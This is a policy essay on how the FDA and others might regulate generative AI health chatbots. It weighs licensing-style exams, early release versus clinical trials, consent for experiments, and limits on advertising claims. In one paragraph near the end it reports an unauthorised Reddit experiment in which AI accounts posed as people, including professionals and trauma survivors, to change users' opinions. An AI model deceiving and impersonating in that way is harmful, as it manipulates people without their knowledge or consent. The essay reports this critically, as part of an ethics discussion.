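According to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), patients, clinicians and medical technology companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and AI developers, supports the two axes but wants clearer rules for placing a product on them, because two companies could otherwise rate similar products differently. It also fears that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the actual risk.

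The Chamber objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that risk depends on how urgent the decision is and whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. This standard is reasonable, and a chatbot that advises on chest pain at two in the morning would still rank as high-risk under it.

Groups representing doctors and other providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The FDA has suggested a median clinician as the standard, but Digital Health Insights points out that it's unclear how this would fit with legal liability when a patient is harmed.

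Others think the paper covers too little. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring but called commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Their concern is justified because even a strict version of the FDA's scheme would leave out the general chatbots that most people now use.

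### Does an exam result mean the same for an AI?

RAPS reports that the FDA took its competency approach partly from researchers who argue that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules. These researchers propose something closer to medical licensing, with exams, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. Utah officials are considering a "digital residency" as one long-term model.

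A medical exam can cover only a small part of medicine, so it relies on a doctor's answers to predict how she would do on other questions. They predict this well because doctors go through similar training and human abilities tend to be correlated. A doctor who can manage diabetic ketoacidosis will almost certainly recognise a bad asthma attack. A normal blood test won't make her forget how dangerous suicidal thoughts are, so examiners don't have to test for that kind of lapse.

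They can't assume the same of an AI. ChatGPT Health recognised strokes and torn aortas but usually underestimated an asthma attack, and its suicide crisis banner disappeared when Ramaswamy and colleagues added irrelevant test results. Few people would have predicted either failure from the product's successes. The Chamber of Commerce makes a related point when it asks the FDA to assess specific tasks instead of general "competency", a term that could imply an AI has human-like abilities.

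Every copy of an AI can also fail in the same way. Imagine 100 kinds of emergency, each affecting 1,000 people a year. If doctors miss 1% of the patients with each kind, they miss 1,000 people. An AI that handles 99 kinds perfectly and misses everyone with the hundredth also misses 1,000 people, so both are 99% accurate. But an exam that covered 20 of the 100 kinds would have an 80% chance of leaving out the one the AI can't handle, and the AI would then get a perfect score. The doctors would score about 99%, which is a fair estimate of their ability. A patient misjudged by one doctor could also get a second opinion from another, but another copy of the same AI might well make the same mistake.

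In other ways, an AI is easier to examine than a doctor. It can answer 100,000 test questions in a day, and the result applies to every copy of the same version. If someone is recording outcomes, an error that the AI repeats a thousand times is also easier to notice than a thousand unrelated errors. A single correction can then reach every user. Regulators could therefore test far more cases directly and infer less from a short exam, although they would still miss any problem that nobody had thought to include.

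Unlike a doctor, a chatbot can be switched to a different model overnight, so its licence would need to name the model version and the task. A new model would have to repeat at least part of the exam and the supervised practice before it took over.

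## Is it right to release the product before the evidence is in?

A staged licence would give an AI more freedom as the evidence builds. Consumer chatbots had that freedom from the start, and hundreds of millions of people now ask them about their health. Companies keep adding health features before the trials have been done, and doctors, ethicists and researchers disagree about whether they should.

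### The case for early release

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks critics should ask what patients would have done without the chatbot. He told Axios (*The era of Doctor AI is already here*, 2026) that bad things may happen, but that "the status quo is dangerous". Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House's COVID response under President Biden, called it absurd to require these tools to be as good as a physician when they are so much more convenient. Jha doesn't think language models are ready to diagnose illness, but he compares them with Google, which people were already using for that.

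Some users would otherwise get no medical advice at all, as Laura Adams, who advises the National Academy of Medicine on AI, points out in Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI*. Rowe (2026), in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, argues that "the burden of proof runs both ways", because existing health systems also harm people, including those on long waiting lists. He compares warnings against medical chatbots to preaching abstinence, which doesn't stop the behaviour and leaves people without good guidance.

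This argument applies to a minority of users. In a survey of American adults by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 19% of those who had used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. The most common major reason, given by 65%, was wanting a quick answer.

Delay can also lead to deaths. An article in Newsday argues that generative AI could help people control chronic conditions, and that good control could prevent up to half of heart attacks, strokes and kidney failures. No one has shown that a chatbot can help people achieve that control. But if a product would prevent even a small share of these illnesses, delaying its release means that some people will become ill who otherwise wouldn't have.

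Waiting for a trial is harder to justify when the model will be obsolete before the results arrive. Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla, whose commentary Ranji discusses, predict that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians can, even physicians who use AI. If they are right, waiting for a long trial of each model would delay better care for patients.

Some failures also appear only in wide use. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, argues that benchmarks may test only the abilities their makers know about, and can't reproduce the settings in which people will use a model. Even a trial with 10,000 conversations would have only about a 1% chance of including a failure that happens once in a million.

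### The case against

The users haven't agreed to take part in an experiment. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* calls generative AI an extreme case of unregulated experimentation, with no formal mechanism for considering harm. Wallace's *The Informed Consent Problem Nobody Is Talking About* applies this to mental health chatbots. Participants in clinical research sometimes mistake a study for personal treatment, and ethics boards make researchers guard against this. Chatbot users may make a similar mistake about what the chatbot can do for them, but a company can offer it to the whole population without any such check.

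The people who most need an alternative to a doctor are also the least protected from bad advice. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a survey of more than 5,500 adults. Among recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. A richer user who gets a wrong answer can more easily check it with a doctor.

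In the same survey, 14% of recent users had skipped a visit in the past month because of what the AI told them. Some of those visits were probably unnecessary, and others might have caught a serious illness. Rowe cites a similar finding, that one in five users decided against seeing a professional, as a reason to improve the advice rather than discourage its use. Neither figure can show whether skipping visits did more harm than good without information about what happened to the people who stayed away.

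Every copy of an AI has the same flaws, so a single flaw, such as overconfidence, can also endanger users everywhere. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test of leading models on 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With a complete history, the models classed 5.2% of cases as too early to decide. With a fifth of the information, they classed only 13.8% that way.

A company also learns little from wide use if it doesn't find out what happened to users. Scientific American reports that a 75-year-old Seattle man died of a treatable leukaemia in December after refusing treatment, reportedly because AI-generated evidence wrongly suggested he had a rare complication. Most harm goes unreported, so we can't tell from one such case how many others there have been.

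Oxford researcher Adam Mahdi argues in the university's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that medical AI needs rigorous testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials. Rebecca Payne, a GP and the study's medical lead, says that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician".

The comparison isn't perfect, because a regulator can keep a new drug off the market, while a general chatbot will answer medical questions unless its maker trains it to refuse. Mahdi's demand is still modest, since his own team tested chatbots on nearly 1,300 people in under eight weeks without releasing anything. So the need for evidence from real people doesn't by itself justify releasing a product to everyone.

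The philosopher Ibo van de Poel reaches a similar view from a broader theory. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) treats the release of an experimental technology as an experiment on society. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) introduces this idea by contrasting the iPhone, which went straight on sale, with a cancer drug, which would have needed a decade of trials. The paper proposes 16 conditions for releasing such technology responsibly, the first of which is that there is no other reasonable way to learn about its risks and benefits. A company that releases a medical AI without first running a cheap test with volunteers doesn't meet this condition.

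### When would a chatbot do more good than harm?

Consider people who have an emergency and ask a chatbot about it. Some would otherwise have stayed at home, and the chatbot gets them to care in time. Others would have gone, and it falsely reassures them. Let *s* be the share who would have sought care in time anyway, *h* the share of the others whom the chatbot helps, and *r* the share of the first group whom it falsely reassures. The net gain is *h*(1 − *s*) − *rs*, and the chatbot breaks even when:

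*s* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *r*)

If *h* is 30% and *r* is 10%, the break-even point is 75%. The chatbot does net good if fewer than 75% of a group would have sought care in time without it, and net harm if more would have. The table applies these rates to 1,000 people with an emergency, except in the last row. All the numbers are invented.

| What people would have without the chatbot | Would seek care in time anyway | Helped | Falsely reassured | Net change in people who get care in time |
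|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor on the telephone | 900 | 30 | 90 | 60 fewer |
| A web search | 600 | 120 | 60 | 60 more |
| No advice until morning | 300 | 210 | 30 | 180 more |
| No advice, and no money for a hospital bill | 300 | 35 | 60 | 25 fewer |

The same chatbot is harmful in the first row and helpful in the second, so Wachter is right to ask about the alternative. But the last row shows that a chatbot isn't always better than nothing. The people in that row have as little access to advice as those in the third. The chatbot helps only 5% of those who would have stayed at home, because most can't afford to follow its advice, and it falsely reassures 20% of the others, who have more reason to welcome an answer that saves them money. Researchers would have to measure these rates among poor users instead of assuming that poor users have the most to gain.

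The table leaves out needless trips to hospital, which Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* also counts as a harm. Suppose the 1,000 emergencies occur among 100,000 users, and the chatbot sends an extra 1% of the other 99,000 to hospital. That would mean 990 needless visits, or about 16 for each of the 60 extra people in the second row who get care in time. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that one catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms. By that standard 16 may be acceptable, though an uninsured person billed for a needless visit might disagree.

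The length of the test matters as well. Suppose a new model will be in use for a year, its users have 1,000 emergencies a week, and the company doesn't know whether the model will get 60 more or 60 fewer people to care in time each week. An eight-week test would reveal which. If the model is good, 480 people miss out while the company waits for the result. If it is harmful, testing first spares 3,120 people. Testing first is better on average if the model has more than about a 13% chance of being harmful. If the test took the whole year, that chance would have to be above 50%.

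This calculation assumes that the test gives the right answer and that the company wouldn't discover the harm after release. With those assumptions, it supports a short test of users' decisions before release, but not a ban on release until a long trial has finished. A company that followed up its users and could withdraw a bad model within weeks would have a stronger case for releasing early.

### Why a diary needs approval and an update doesn't

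Cao and colleagues needed an ethics board's approval to ask 25 patients to keep diaries about the chatbots they used, and they gave every participant an introduction stressing that chatbots don't replace professional care. A company can change the model that answers millions of people's medical questions without getting such approval or giving users such an introduction.

In the United States, the main federal rules on research with human subjects, known as the Common Rule, mostly cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund. They usually don't apply to a company that pays for tests of its own product, and a simple update doesn't count as research.

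Van de Poel thinks individual consent often doesn't suit new technology. Developers may not be able to identify everyone affected, and requiring all of them to agree would let one person block something that benefits everyone else. Developers also can't tell people about risks nobody knows about yet. His framework instead requires that a democratically legitimate body approves the experiment, and that people know about it, can influence it and can withdraw. These problems are smaller for a chatbot than for a nuclear power station because the company can ask each user for consent at login, though it can't ask the patients who will wait longer if the chatbot sends too many people to their hospital.

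Companies often run A/B tests, in which they randomly give some users version A and others version B to see which works better. Meyer (2015), a lawyer and bioethicist, argues that when nobody knows which is better, it is sometimes more ethical to run the test without consent than to impose version A on everyone based on intuition. *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, 2019) goes further and argues that health systems and other organisations that can randomise often have an ethical obligation to find out what their policies do. A rule that burdens only the comparison gives a company a reason to make the change without testing it.

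Meyer and colleagues also surveyed public attitudes. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* reports that many participants who read about an A/B test objected that nobody had asked for consent. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a leader imposing an untested policy on everyone raised consent. *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) disputes the finding that people dislike experiments more than the policies being compared. It reports that the aversion disappears in the seven scenarios tested once a statistical problem is corrected. The ethical argument doesn't depend on this dispute, because an inconsistent rule would be bad even if the public didn't object to experiments.

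But Meyer's argument covers only a choice between versions that a company could reasonably give to everyone. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses comments from an unauthorised experiment on the discussion site Reddit. AI accounts in the experiment tried to change users' opinions while posing as people, including professionals and people with traumatic experiences. The experiment ended early, and users objected to the deception and impersonation as well as the lack of consent. A medical equivalent would be a company making its chatbot more reassuring for half its users with chest pain to see whether they came back more often.

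The inconsistency could also be fixed by setting stricter requirements for product changes rather than relaxing those for studies. Comparing two sensible versions might require only a quick independent review, plus individual consent when researchers want medical records or expose people to extra risk. Companies should also publish the results so that others can learn from them. The Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research, calls for publication, but none of van de Poel's 16 conditions does.

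### Between a ban and a free-for-all

A limited release, like the first months of ChatGPT Health, exposes fewer people to any fault, and van de Poel's framework calls for this gradual expansion. Utah's pilot and the FDA's TEMPO programme follow the same idea. Michelle Mello argues in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that the pilot deserves careful analysis instead of outright dismissal because patients face real barriers to care. But a small release won't reveal much about rare harms. If one user in 1,000 has an emergency, only about ten in a group of 10,000 will have one.

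A study group of users who gave consent could be much larger. The company would invite users to join, tell them what it was testing and ask to check their hospital records, while everyone else kept the ordinary product. If one in 40 of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each week agreed, the group would be large enough for a trial of missed emergencies. Those who joined might not be typical users, because 77% of adults in the KFF survey were concerned about the privacy of medical information they give to AI tools. This still seems the best of the middle courses, because it is the only one in which the company both asks people's permission and finds out what happens to them.

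Outside researchers could do more testing if companies let them. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to learn whether chatbots give different health advice to users with different locations, beliefs and circumstances, but found no reliable way to do it. The products didn't show which information about a user affected the answers, and the researchers couldn't always reset them to a clean state. Terms of service and bot detection restricted large tests, and models changed without a traceable version number. The paper therefore doesn't establish whether the advice differs unfairly.

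Gorijavolu and colleagues want companies to publish version numbers and the kinds of personal information that influence health answers. They also want a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish researchers who test products responsibly. These changes could begin immediately without burdening users. They would mainly improve the evidence on the products' answers, because outsiders would still need health records to study outcomes.

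### Limiting what companies may claim

A company could also release a product early but advertise only what it has shown the product can do. The Petrie-Flom Center article that calls ChatGPT Health a medical device also finds its name misleading, since OpenAI says the product isn't for diagnosis. Anthropic is more cautious in Scientific American, where a spokesperson says Claude is "not designed or marketed for making clinical diagnoses".

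Under such a rule, OpenAI could advertise that physicians preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to physician-written ones, as long as it named the model and described the test. It could not claim from this that ChatGPT looks after people better than a doctor does. People with no alternative could still use the product, and the company could make a broader claim if a broader study supported it.

Advertising matters because many users already trust chatbots as they would a professional. In the KFF survey, 65% of people who used AI for health said they did so at least partly because they considered its information as reliable as a provider's. But honest advertising would leave much of the risk in place, because some people evidently act on advice they don't fully trust. Raynes and Maese found that only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, while 14% had skipped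 a visit because of it.

Companies may also be poor judges of what they have shown. David Blumenthal, a former president of the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, told Axios that rating agencies might one day assess how reliable each chatbot is for different purposes. Separate ratings would be more useful than a single score, because a chatbot might deserve a high mark for explaining lab results and a low one for telling people with chest pain whether they can stay at home.
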